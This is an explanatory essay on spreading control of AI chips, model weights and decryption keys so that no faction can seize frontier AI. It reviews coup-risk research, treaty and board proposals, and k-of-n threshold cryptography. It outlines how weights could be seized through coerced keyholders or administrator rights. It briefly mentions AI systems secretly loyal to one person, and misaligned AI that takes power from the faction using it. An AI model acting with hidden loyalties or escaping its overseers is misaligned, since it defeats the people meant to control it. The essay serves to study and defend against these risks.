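# Distributing control of AI computing power and model weights so that no single group can seize them

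## What a group seizing AI would need to control

A handful of companies develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, and train and run them on specialised chips in large data centres. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what would happen if one small group gained sole control of such models and used them against its own country. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at the work a power grab takes, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They argue that a group with millions of copies of such a system could stage a coup without most of the people whose help coups have always needed.

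One possible defence is to divide the chips, the models and the authority to use them among several parties, so that a group that captures one party's share should be able to do little with it. Whether this works depends on what there is to capture. A faction is a group that tries to take sole control without a lawful right to it, whether its members are company leaders, a head of state, officers or outsiders. A faction has seized a model or a set of chips when it can use them and has shut out everyone else with a say over them.

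### Weights and chips

An AI model starts as an architecture, a mathematical structure with a huge number of adjustable values. Training runs vast amounts of text and other data through this structure and repeatedly adjusts the values to improve the output. The final values are the model weights, which are stored as a file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. Training a frontier model takes a cluster, which is a large set of AI chips connected to work on one job, usually in one data centre.

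Running the finished model is called inference. The chips take in the user's text and produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading the weights from memory again for each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) does the calculations for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download. Its trillion weights, at half a byte each, take up about 500 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. One rack of 72 Nvidia chips can hold them and, in theory, answer about 870 users at once before more users slow the others down.

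A copy of the weights is useless without chips, but this protects less than one might hope because a single rack is not hard to buy or hide. A single rack could not run a large AI workforce, however. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million Nvidia chips of two recent types sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 500 million tokens a second on the long tasks typical of AI agents. At 35 tokens a second per session, the slowest speed Epoch AI allows, those chips could run at most 14 million sessions at once. A million AI workers of this kind would therefore need at least 240,000 chips, and only the largest technology companies operate that many.

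A group that seizes a computing cluster but no model weights has to train its own model. The largest training run among Epoch AI's key figures, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That would take a 72-chip rack more than twenty years at its full rated speed. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could do it in weeks, but the research behind the run would be harder to reproduce. Only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Most of the rest paid for experiments, basic research and creating training data. Seizing the cluster would not give the group the results of those experiments.

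The group could immediately load an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.6, but it would gain little from doing so because its opponents could use the same model.

Model weights are scarcer than computing power. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that rebuilding a model takes computing power, data and algorithmic improvements, whereas someone who already has the weights needs only chips for inference and the architecture, which the weights may reveal.

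### What sole use requires, and who has it now

To run a frontier model without outside help and keep it running, a group needs seven things: a copy of the weights, the keys to decrypt them, enough chips, administrator rights over the machines, power and network links, staff, and freedom from legal or armed interference.

A model's developer holds its weights, but other companies often do too. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, rents out models from several developers. AWS's *Data protection* explains that when a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the software for running and training it into accounts that an Amazon team owns and operates, and that the developer cannot access. Contracts can also give a second company a claim to the weights. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep rights covering its model weights and inference code, and under a later amendment Microsoft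 has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. Having a licence does not mean that Microsoft has a copy of the weights, but it gives Microsoft a lawful reason to ask for one.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Google and Meta own theirs. When a developer rents its chips, control is already divided, though not by design, because the developer's leaders cannot run their own model at scale unless a cloud company keeps serving them.

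Decryption keys matter because a developer can store the weights encrypted but must decrypt them to run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for inference at this scale. The keys usually sit with the developer or in a key-management service that the cloud company operates under the developer's rules. Confidential computing can tighten those rules. It uses hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing, and the key service can withhold a key until the hardware provides proof of which program it is running. A keyholder is any person or body whose approval or secret key is needed for an action.

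Administrator rights are less conspicuous than keys but may be more valuable. Cloud services have a control plane, a set of interfaces that lets administrators shut down, copy or reconfigure services and change their security policies. If one of those policies determines when a key is released, anyone allowed to change it has a way to get the key. The developer's administrators hold these rights over its own systems, and the cloud company's administrators hold them over the layer underneath. Some cloud companies restrict their own staff. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro System to give its operators no access to customers' machines, and a third party checked the design.

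Utilities and grid operators supply the electricity, and telecommunications carriers supply the links between sites. The data centre's owner stands between these suppliers and the AI company. A faction could not easily supply its own power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as 1.5 million average American homes.

Staff are the engineers and technicians at the developer and the cloud company who keep a cluster running and know how to improve the model. Their knowledge is hard to confiscate. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that such know-how, unlike weights, generally does not exist as one digital object but is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Staff are also the item on the list most likely to become less necessary. Forethought warns that once AI systems can do the research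 themselves, a company's leaders could replace the researchers, including those who might refuse to cooperate or tell outsiders.

Finally, the group would need freedom from interference, which courts, regulators, police and armed forces can each take away. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that an export-control restriction was enough to get certain frontier models withdrawn worldwide at short notice. Force is even faster. According to RAND, soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup and held at gunpoint employees who resisted.

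### The likely factions

Forethought considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Each starts with a different part of the list. The head of an AI company has access to the weights, the keys, the administrators and the staff, but has no troops and often no chips. A head of state can use the law and the police, but lacks a working model and people willing to operate it. A military officer can seize a data center, which would provide chips and perhaps an encrypted copy of the weights.

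These starting positions fit the two ordinary forms of coup that Davidson describes in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers seize key buildings and persuade the rest of the army that the coup has succeeded, sometimes with only a minority of the forces behind them. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes courts, legislatures and other checks on his power until none can stop him. Davidson thinks AI makes executive coups noticeably more plausible. One of his two main reasons is that a leader who has powerful AI and can deny his opponents anything similar gains a large advantage in political manoeuvring.

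Forethought identifies three risk factors. An AI workforce openly loyal to one leader could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve an institution. A few people could also gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, either because rising costs or government centralisation leave only one or two leading projects, or because executives and officials inside a project keep the best systems for themselves.

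Dividing control of chips and weights mainly addresses the danger of exclusive access. It does little about a robot army that its makers openly trained to obey the president, since every keyholder may have approved that army in good faith. It helps somewhat, indirectly, against secret loyalties, because a chief executive who cannot train or alter a model alone will find it harder to plant a hidden loyalty unnoticed. Forethought stresses that exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse, and it recommends other remedies besides sharing capabilities among independent parties.

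### Seizure, theft and AI acting on its own

Theft of weights by outsiders differs from seizure, although the two share many of the same methods. When a spy copies the weights, the developer can still use its model, so the theft adds a holder, whereas a seizure would leave only one. This difference affects the choice of defence, because distributing more copies to more holders makes it harder for a faction to shut everyone else out but also makes it easier for a thief to find a badly guarded copy.

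RAND's 2024 study of weight theft lists 38 ways to get at model weights, from stolen passwords to military takeover. For state attackers, it mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret, but RAND warns that companies would have a significantly harder time protecting their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power at home. A state acting against a company on its own soil is one of the central cases of seizure.

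A seizure also does not require an AI that pursues its own aims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power among people without acting independently, even when it does exactly what its operators intend. The paper cautions that concentrated influence is not in itself a catastrophe, and that one must also show how the influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. A human seizure of power can, however, end in a loss of control to AI. Forethought describes a faction that stages a coup with AI systems whose real aims it has misjudged, succeeds for a time, and then loses power to the systems. Dividing control among people could deny such a faction the AI systems it needs, but it was not designed to contain an AI that has begun to work against all of them.

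### Four things that can be divided

"Shared control" can refer to at least four arrangements, and a proposal may include one without the others.

Control of an AI model has four parts. The first is authority under the rules to approve training, copying or running the model, which can be divided by requiring a board vote or a court's permission. The second is possession of the secret keys that the machines require before they will decrypt the weights or start a job. The third is operation of the machines, through the logins and physical access needed to reconfigure them, copy from them or switch them off. The fourth is the machines' location, which determines whose police can enter the site. Dispersal means spreading clusters or copies of the weights over several sites, operators or countries. Dispersal over sites alone changes only the location.

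If a company spreads its chips evenly over ten data centres in ten countries but manages them all from one administrator's account, an army that storms one building captures only a tenth of the chips. A group that takes over the account would control all ten sites within hours, whether it got in by ordering the administrator to cooperate, bribing him or stealing his password.

Some existing systems come close to giving one group this control. According to AWS, Bedrock keeps a separate account for each model developer in every region where it operates, but the same Amazon team owns and runs all of them. In its security policy for data centres in partner countries, OpenAI promises that no person or organisation will gain access to its models without its direct approval. This is sensible protection against theft, but it doesn't divide control, because OpenAI still decides who gets access even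 when the data centres are abroad.

Five keyholders in five countries may all have to approve before a model starts, but once it is running, its unencrypted weights are in the memory of the operator's machines. If the operator can copy them, a group trying to seize the model needs the five approvals only once, and it could get them for a purpose that looks innocent.

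## Proposals for dividing control, and the case for keeping it in one place

None of the institutions that researchers have proposed for dividing control of frontier AI exists yet. A reader can test the proposals for consistency, for example by working out which members could block which others, but cannot tell from argument alone whether governments would sign up or whether a keyholder would still refuse after a president had threatened him. Most of the proposals also assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the paid work people do, may arrive soon and give its owner a long lead. If several developers stay roughly level instead, no group gets exclusive access to the best systems, and the more drastic schemes lose much of their purpose.

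How many projects should build frontier AI is a separate question from how many parties should control each project. A country could have five AI companies that are each controlled by one person, or a single national project that needs nine signatures to act.

### Sharing authority and access inside a country

Forethought's 2025 report on coups recommends sharing both authority over AI development and access to AI capabilities.

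Control would be divided first within each AI company, which would have a strong, independent board and give employees a say even after AI could replace them. Several companies would develop frontier models, and separate firms would ideally own the different stages of the supply chain. Contracts between companies and governments would let each side veto especially dangerous projects or deployments. Countries could share decisions by treaty, as the United States and Britain did for the atomic bomb in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, or develop frontier AI in more than one place.

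Government oversight would come from several branches. Legislators from every major party would be told what the models can do and who is using them. The legislature and the executive would both have to supervise weapons research that uses AI, and a court might have the power to veto unlawful orders to large groups of autonomous weapons.

Forethought thinks contracts are an especially promising tool because they are fairly easy to put in place and a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. That protection lasts only while the government respects the contract. A head of state with a compliant legislature could change the law, and one without such a legislature could threaten the company. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its safeguards. It answers that anyone who loses a veto has a reason to fight for it, and that many leaders would consider seizing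 power only if they had an easy opportunity. The first point is stronger because it rests on the interests of people who already have some power, while the second is a guess about motives.

Access is harder to divide, because sharing a dangerous capability reduces the risk of a coup but raises the risk of proliferation. If only one actor can use AI to design weapons, the risk of a coup is very high. Giving everyone access removes that actor's exclusive advantage, but it also gives the capability to terrorists and foreign enemies. Forethought recommends giving such capabilities to several trusted parties and having several parties monitor their use. Training the model to refuse everyone may not be safer, because an insider who can remove the refusals would have exclusive access to the capability.

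The right amount of sharing varies with the capability. Forethought would keep military capabilities within government, under several bodies. It would give cyber capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Employees and auditors would share the ability to do AI research, to guard against secret loyalties. Forethought would generally give strategy and persuasion capabilities to the public or, failing that, to board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.

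Equal access to a model does not give equal power. Forethought notes that the danger of exclusive access returns if many people can use a model but only a few have the computing power to get the most out of it. An opposition party with a few accounts could do much less with the model than a president with a large computing cluster. Meaningful sharing would also require reserving computing power for the other parties, but Forethought does not work out how much.

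### An international project with nine founding members

Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, worries in its *AGI and World Government* that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improves quickly enough. His plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which comes with a draft treaty in plain English, accepts centralisation but tries to divide control of the result. MacAskill supports such a project only tentatively. He expects many of the details to be wrong and gives them so that others can find the faults.

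The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. Without the project's approval, members could not train a model outside it using more than 10²⁷ operations, about twice the computation used to train Grok 4.

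Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to stop switches, which shut chips down on receiving a command. The weights would be encrypted and, if the technology allows, each founding member would hold a part, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. MacAskill includes the switches and the divided encryption specifically to guard against the United States taking over the data centres once AGI exists.

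This design concentrates control in one project so that it can be guarded better, but that also makes the project more valuable to seize. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly for at least a short time, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. A monopoly also means that no outside developer has a comparable model with which to resist a faction that captures the project. The project therefore needs much stronger safeguards than one of five competing companies would.

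#### The keys

The weights would be under a k-of-n rule, requiring approval from at least six of the nine keyholders, or two-thirds. A known mathematical method can split a key so that any six parts restore it but five reveal nothing.

A group can block decryption if fewer than k keyholders remain outside it, so the smallest blocking group has n − k + 1 members, which is four here. The United States would need five partners to decrypt the weights. But any six of the other eight members could decrypt them without the United States, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude it. Those six countries might also have chips to run the model on, since half of the computing power would be outside the United States.

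MacAskill presents the key rule as a protection against American defection, and it works as one while the weights are locked. But it also gives New Zealand the same weight as the United States, and an American government would probably object to that. If it insisted that no group could decrypt the weights without it, the rule would have to become "the United States and any five others". The allies would keep their blocking power, since any four of them could still refuse.

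#### The votes

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, meaning their share of the investment. The United States would have 52 percent, and the other eight founding members would share 15 percent. MacAskill reserves another 10 percent for all countries in good standing, including those that stay outside the project but agree not to train frontier models. Newcomers could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could buy equity too, but they would have no vote.

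A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States, with 52 percent, could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could veto any of them. These include which company to hire, what limits to put on the model's behaviour, when to deploy it, whether to release its weights and how to amend the treaty. MacAskill intends the two-thirds rule to constrain the United States too, but whether it does depends on how much of the equity carries votes.

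| Equity that carries votes | US share of the votes | What the US still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| All but the 10 reserved points | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All but the 23 points for sale | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Only the founding members' 67 points | 77.6% | Nothing |

The 23 points for sale would carry no votes until they were bought, and still none if companies bought them all. In either case, the United States would have a two-thirds majority by itself, unless unvoted equity counts towards the total, which MacAskill leaves open. If the 10 reserved points carry votes, the US share of the vote would fall below two-thirds only once other countries had bought more than one of the 23 points.

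MacAskill's main proposal would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, so the United States would have to persuade five of its eight partners. The draft treaty, perhaps by mistake, leaves out this requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, even if all the equity were voted, the United States could get the 14.7 points it lacks from newcomers and countries in good standing, and overrule all eight founding partners. Since amending the treaty is itself a major decision, it could then try to abolish the rule about the keys.

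The list of major decisions also omits starting a training run, choosing who operates the data centres and setting their security policies. An American majority could make these choices alone and so decide who has administrator rights, which could offer a way round the key rule once a model was running.

#### The stop switches

MacAskill writes that the leaders of all the founding members would have access to the stop switches, but does not say whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, any member could shut down the whole project, and a faction that captured the weakest government could blackmail the others by threatening a shutdown. If all nine members had to agree, the switches would be useless against the United States, which would refuse. Requiring eight or fewer to agree would let the others act without the United States, and requiring, for example, three or four would also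 make an accidental or malicious shutdown harder.

MacAskill suspects that the United States might not accept such switches. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding member owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy that fraction at any time. This would remove the danger of one member shutting everyone down. But a United States that defected would keep every chip it owned, so the size of each country's fraction would matter more than the switch.

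#### The precedent and its limits

The plan borrows from Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the global communications satellite network in the 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points beyond the American share. For some of them, including budgets and contracts, this requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them.

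In Intelsat, the United States accepted a voting rule that made it depend on allies, even though it could have built the system alone at the time. Intelsat's wording of the rule is safer than a bare two-thirds requirement because the United States still needed allied votes when its share grew.

The satellite organisation's first agreements were temporary and favoured the United States. The permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, capped its vote at 40 percent. MacAskill similarly proposes an interim treaty, with permanent terms due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first. But the fact that American negotiators gave up their majority in an organisation that ran satellites is not evidence that a country would do the same five years after gaining half the world's most powerful AI workforce.

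The plan also divides control among countries but not within them. It treats the United States as one member with one part of the key, one block of votes and half of the computing power. A president who had already overcome the courts and Congress would control all three. He would still need five foreign governments to decrypt a new model, which is a serious obstacle, but the design does not help American officials and citizens who might want to stop him earlier.

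### Boards, partnerships and minority vetoes

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make AGI development safer if the United States government has put it into one project, without arguing that the project should exist. Her central proposal is a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions Congress would make legally binding. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step, from starting a training run to using the finished model inside the project or giving it access to more systems.

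Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could have a designated person halt a run immediately. Keeping it halted would require approval from successively higher levels, up to the board. The President could also order a halt, but the same designated person would have to carry it out, because the data centres would have no connection to outside networks.

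Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling the board's appointments on those of the bodies that supervise American nuclear facilities. On one of them, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the President nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and at most three may belong to the same party. If the AI board had five members and a supermajority meant two-thirds, every major decision would need four votes, so at least one would have to come from outside the President's party. Three members of that party could still pass decisions that needed only a simple majority.

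The board's narrow remit is the main gap in its protection against a seizure. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to confine it as far as possible to technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to others, partly so that the board itself does not become too powerful. She puts the wider problem of concentrated power outside her scope. A faction in the White House could therefore take a model that the board had correctly judged safe and use it against political opponents, unless doing so required new permissions. The board's authority would also rest on law alone, though her design does not rule out splitting the decryption keys among its members, which would give a refusal some physical effect.

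Another approach is to build a rival to the leading projects. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have strong AI researchers but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. The group excludes the United States and China. Members would pool chips, data and researchers in a few core facilities, fewer than one per member state. They project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the cluster for it about $20.6 billion, which are substantial sums that a group of countries could afford.

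Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership's appointed leadership to make decisions quickly, with oversight by the member states, but they set no voting rule. They also leave the founding members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them. Without these details, it is impossible to say how well the partnership would resist capture from within. The partnership would divide control by adding a separate developer outside the two leading countries. If a faction seized every American model, other governments could still defend themselves with a model of their own, provided the partnership had stayed close to the frontier. However, the partnership would still need American chips, and a hostile United States could refuse to sell more.

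A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored sites under an international body. A minority of member states, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off computing power anywhere in the system. Among nine equal members, three would be enough. This low threshold would make it hard for a coalition to shield a dangerous project, while still preventing any single state from stopping everyone else. It would also let any three members extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. The proposal allows for a higher threshold.

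The scheme's last resort is a missile attack. The sites would be far from cities so that a state could strike them if the international body itself fell into the wrong hands. This check would not depend on a working network link or a vote, but only states with suitable weapons could use it, and they would have to risk war to enforce the rules. An attack could deny a faction the chips at the sites, but it could not return control to the rightful keyholders.

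### The case for one guarded project

Many people who worry about the same dangers from AI conclude that control should be concentrated instead. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a highly secure international institution as the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. There are three main arguments for concentrating development in this way, and each has a reply. Most of the replies come from Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

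Security is the most concrete part of the case for keeping control in one place. Every extra project has its own buildings, software, staff and copies of the weights, and a thief needs to succeed only once, so the least careful project matters most. For illustration, if each of five projects had an independent 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Once a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights, the loss is also permanent, whereas a government can replace a bad chief executive.

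Davidson and Hadshar accept that one project would be easier to protect if other things were equal, but they doubt that they would be. A single project would be a more tempting target, so it would face earlier and more determined attacks. In the illustration above, its advantage would disappear if its yearly risk rose from 5 to 23 percent. A very large project would also have more employees and buildings to guard. They also think the government could supply or require strong security at several companies. This is their weakest reply, because it relies on the state securing five companies well when it may struggle to secure one project.

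Security is the strongest reason for guarding the weights in one place, but it is a reason to avoid extra copies, not to limit who shares authority over them. One site could require approval from nine keyholders before releasing the weights, and a thief who stole one part of the key could not use it. More keyholders would mean more people to bribe or threaten, but a faction would have to succeed with several of them.

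The second worry is that companies competing to be first have an incentive to skimp on safety. Each additional developer also increases the chance that somebody builds an AI that escapes human control. One cautious project would not help if a careless rival finished three months later. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, acknowledges that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

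Davidson and Hadshar answer that regulation could slow a race between companies, and that competition sometimes improves safety, since rivals examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible. They say merging the Western projects would pool their chips and might lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the weights. A country that had centralised in order to win might also find it politically harder to stop. They conclude that merging would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but could either slow or intensify the race with China.

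The third argument for keeping control in one place is that decisions can be made faster. If a model shows signs of danger, one director can halt all work that afternoon, whereas five companies or nine governments have to be persuaded separately. This is a real advantage in an emergency, but divided control can also allow a quick stop. In the designs of Hastings-Woodhouse and of multi-sovereign deterrence, a few people can stop the project, but many must agree to restart it. The advantage is doubtful for everyday decisions. Davidson and Hadshar expect a centralised project to be more bureaucratic than competing companies, and MacAskill lists bureaucracy among the drawbacks of an international one.

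But a single project entrusted with control could itself seize power. No rival would have the skill and the motive to expose its wrongdoing, and it could keep its best models to itself without losing customers. It would also be closer to the government, since a president could give it attention that would otherwise be divided among several projects. Davidson and Hadshar consider ways to limit this power, such as restricting the project to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, then requiring it to share its models with many companies that would adapt and sell them. They have seen no plan that seems nearly strong enough, because the project could ignore such policies once it was powerful, whereas a company cannot remove its competitors by changing a policy.

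Davidson and Hadshar judge that centralising is probably harmful on balance, but stress that they are very unsure. Their judgement rests partly on putting the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with those of its makers) below 10 percent, an estimate many readers will dispute. Someone who thinks it is 50 percent could accept nearly everything they say about coups and still prefer one project. For that person, the sensible response to the coup risk is to divide authority within the project, with something like the six-of-nine rule, before the project has anything worth seizing.

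### Giving the weights to everyone

Publishing a model's weights disperses control the most, because nobody can take sole control of a file that thousands of people already have. There is no key to steal or administrator to bribe, and a head of state who took over the developer's offices would not deprive anyone else of the model. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties could use it to detect a plot and plan a response. For this reason, Forethought wants the public to have access to AI's general skills in strategy and analysis wherever possible.

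The objection is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer can close an online account or refuse to renew a key, but it can't delete copies from other people's drives. If a published model turns out to help with making biological weapons, any later safeguard comes too late for that model. This seems decisive for capabilities that are mainly useful for attack. The objection is much weaker for the strategic and political skills that Forethought wants to share, because one person's monopoly on those skills is itself the danger.

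Publishing weights also does not redistribute chips. A citizen with the published weights and one rack of chips would face a faction that might have thousands of times as many chips running the same model. The public could get advice as good as the faction's, but could not match the amount of work its AI systems did. Open weights would therefore help more against a faction that relied on having better advice than against one that relied on running many AI systems at once.

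Abecassis and colleagues also see a timing problem with relying on open weights. They estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on some abilities, and another of their estimates puts the gap at more than six months. They expect the gap to widen because security agencies will press developers not to publish models that could serve as weapons. If they are right, developers will stop publishing their newest models at about the point where AI becomes useful for a coup, and very few people will control those models.

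Davidson and Hadshar mention a compromise in which the leading developer would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. (Effective computing power also counts improvements in training methods.) The leader would keep a limited advantage, and a faction that captured the leader would face several organisations with models not far behind. Each buyer would be another place from which a thief could steal weights, although the stolen model would be older than the one the leader was using.

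## The mathematics of requiring several keyholders

A k-of-n rule can rest on a law or a promise, which people can break under pressure. Cryptographers can also build the rule into the key itself, so that a group of fewer than k keyholders cannot decrypt the weights.

Ordinary locks could, in principle, require several keyholders to act together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. For each possible group of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open and that each of the other six can. This requires 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Requiring six of nine keyholders would take 126 locks and 56 keys per person. Shamir's method replaces the locks and keys with one number per person.

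### Splitting a key into shares

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. In general, k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, which is a sum of multiples of powers of x up to xᵏ⁻¹. To share a secret number, a dealer makes it the constant term of such a polynomial, picks the other coefficients at random, and gives each keyholder the polynomial's value at a different point. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of keyholders, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by that prime.

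Suppose the rule is 3-of-5, the prime is 17 and the secret is 7. The dealer draws 3 and 5 at random, which gives f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x². For the second keyholder, f(2) = 7 + 6 + 20 = 33, and the share is the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 16. The five shares, for x = 1 to 5, are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11.

The secret is f(0), which the dealer gives to nobody. The first three keyholders can recover it by computing 3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7. This works because, for any polynomial f(x) = a + bx + cx², the coefficient of a in 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, that of b is 3 − 6 + 3 = 0, and that of c is 3 − 12 + 9 = 0, so the result is a, the secret. Other trios use different multipliers. In any trio, the multiplier for the keyholder at point xᵢ is the product of xⱼ/(xⱼ − xᵢ) over the other two members. For the second, fourth and fifth keyholders, the multipliers are 9, −5 and −3 modulo 17,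 and 9·16 − 5·14 − 3·11 = 41, which is 7 modulo 17.

If only the first two keyholders pool their shares, they can calculate that the secret equals f(3) − 3, but they do not know f(3), which could be any number from 0 to 16. Each value would give a different secret. Because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, so the pair know no more about the secret than someone with no shares. TU Berlin's *Shamir's Secret Sharing* gives the general theorem that, whatever the secret is, the shares of any group smaller than the threshold are uniformly random.

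A faction with five of the six required shares could use every AI chip in the world to analyze them and still learn nothing about the key, because this protection does not depend on a calculation being hard. The faction would have to attack something else, such as the encryption of the weights or a sixth keyholder.

Each share is as long as the secret. Splitting a 500-gigabyte weights file among nine holders this way would produce 4,500 gigabytes of shares. It is much easier to encrypt the file with a short key and split only the key.

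Keyholders can also replace their shares without changing the secret, by using a new random polynomial with the same constant term. If the new polynomial is g(x) = 7 + x + 2x², the third keyholder's new share is 11. A thief who had copied the first two old shares and then stole this new one would compute 3·15 − 3·16 + 11 = 8 instead of the secret, 7. Shamir recommended changing the polynomial frequently because a thief must then collect enough shares from the same polynomial.

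### Using a key without assembling it

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert their cards, and a machine rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Anyone who has tampered with the machine can copy the key before it is destroyed and then sign cheques without the executives. The same weakness exists in Vault, a HashiCorp program that stores passwords and keys for other software. A default installation uses five shares and a threshold of three, as Antwi (2026) shows in *HashiCorp Vault*, and the server combines the shares when it starts.

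Threshold cryptography removes that moment. Each keyholder uses a share to do part of the calculation and sends only the result. In ElGamal encryption, for instance, an encrypted message comes with a number c, and anyone who can raise c to the power of the secret key can read the message. With the shares above, the first three keyholders would compute c¹⁵, c¹⁶ and c¹⁰. Whoever collects the results cubes the first, divides by the cube of the second and multiplies by the third. The exponents combine as 45 − 48 + 10, which gives c⁷. This unlocks the message without the key, 7, appearing on any machine. With numbers of realistic size, no known method would let an ordinary computer work out the key from c⁷ in a useful time.

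The collector can read that one message and must ask again to read the next. For AI, the message would normally be the short key to one weights file. Each new model would therefore need a new approval, but whoever receives its key can open the file as often as they like.

Keyholders can sign in a similar way. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a 2019 report from the US standards agency, describes a version for RSA, a widely used signature method. The dealer splits the private key into three numbers that add up to it. Each holder signs the message with one of them, and multiplying the three results gives an ordinary signature that anyone can check. This version needs all three holders, but a modified one works with any k of n. Chips that start a job only after checking a signature could enforce such a rule with the same check, however many keyholders are required.

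An ordinary-looking signature also hides who approved, which a court would want to know after an attempted seizure. In a multi-signature, each signer has a separate key, and the verifier decides which combinations of signers count. NIST gives the example of a signature that is valid only with one signer from each of three groups with different roles in an organisation. A country could require one approval each from the AI company, the legislature and a court, so a faction that controlled everyone at the company would still need the other two approvals.

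The dealer is a risk because it knows the whole key. An AI company that generated the key and handed out nine shares could keep a copy and ignore the nine holders. The holders can avoid this by generating the key together. Each holder picks a random number, deals shares of it to the whole group, and then adds up the shares they received. The sums are shares of a key that nobody has seen. But the company had the unencrypted weights when it finished training, and no method of sharing keys can prove that it erased every copy.

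Researchers published the first threshold schemes around 1990, but official standards are still some way off. In January 2026, Brandão and Peralta's *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* invited proposals for generating keys, signing and decrypting without combining the secret key in any one place. By October, NIST had received 60 preliminary proposals, many designed to withstand quantum computers, but had not confirmed deadlines for the full submissions.

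### What a six-of-nine rule buys

The proposed international project would use a six-of-nine rule. Suppose a faction has a 20 percent chance (an illustrative figure) of coercing each keyholder, and its success with one does not affect its chances with the others. There are 84 ways to choose six holders out of nine, so the chance that the faction gets exactly six is 84 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8³, or 0.28 percent. Adding the much smaller chances of seven, eight and nine gives about 0.3 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single keyholder.

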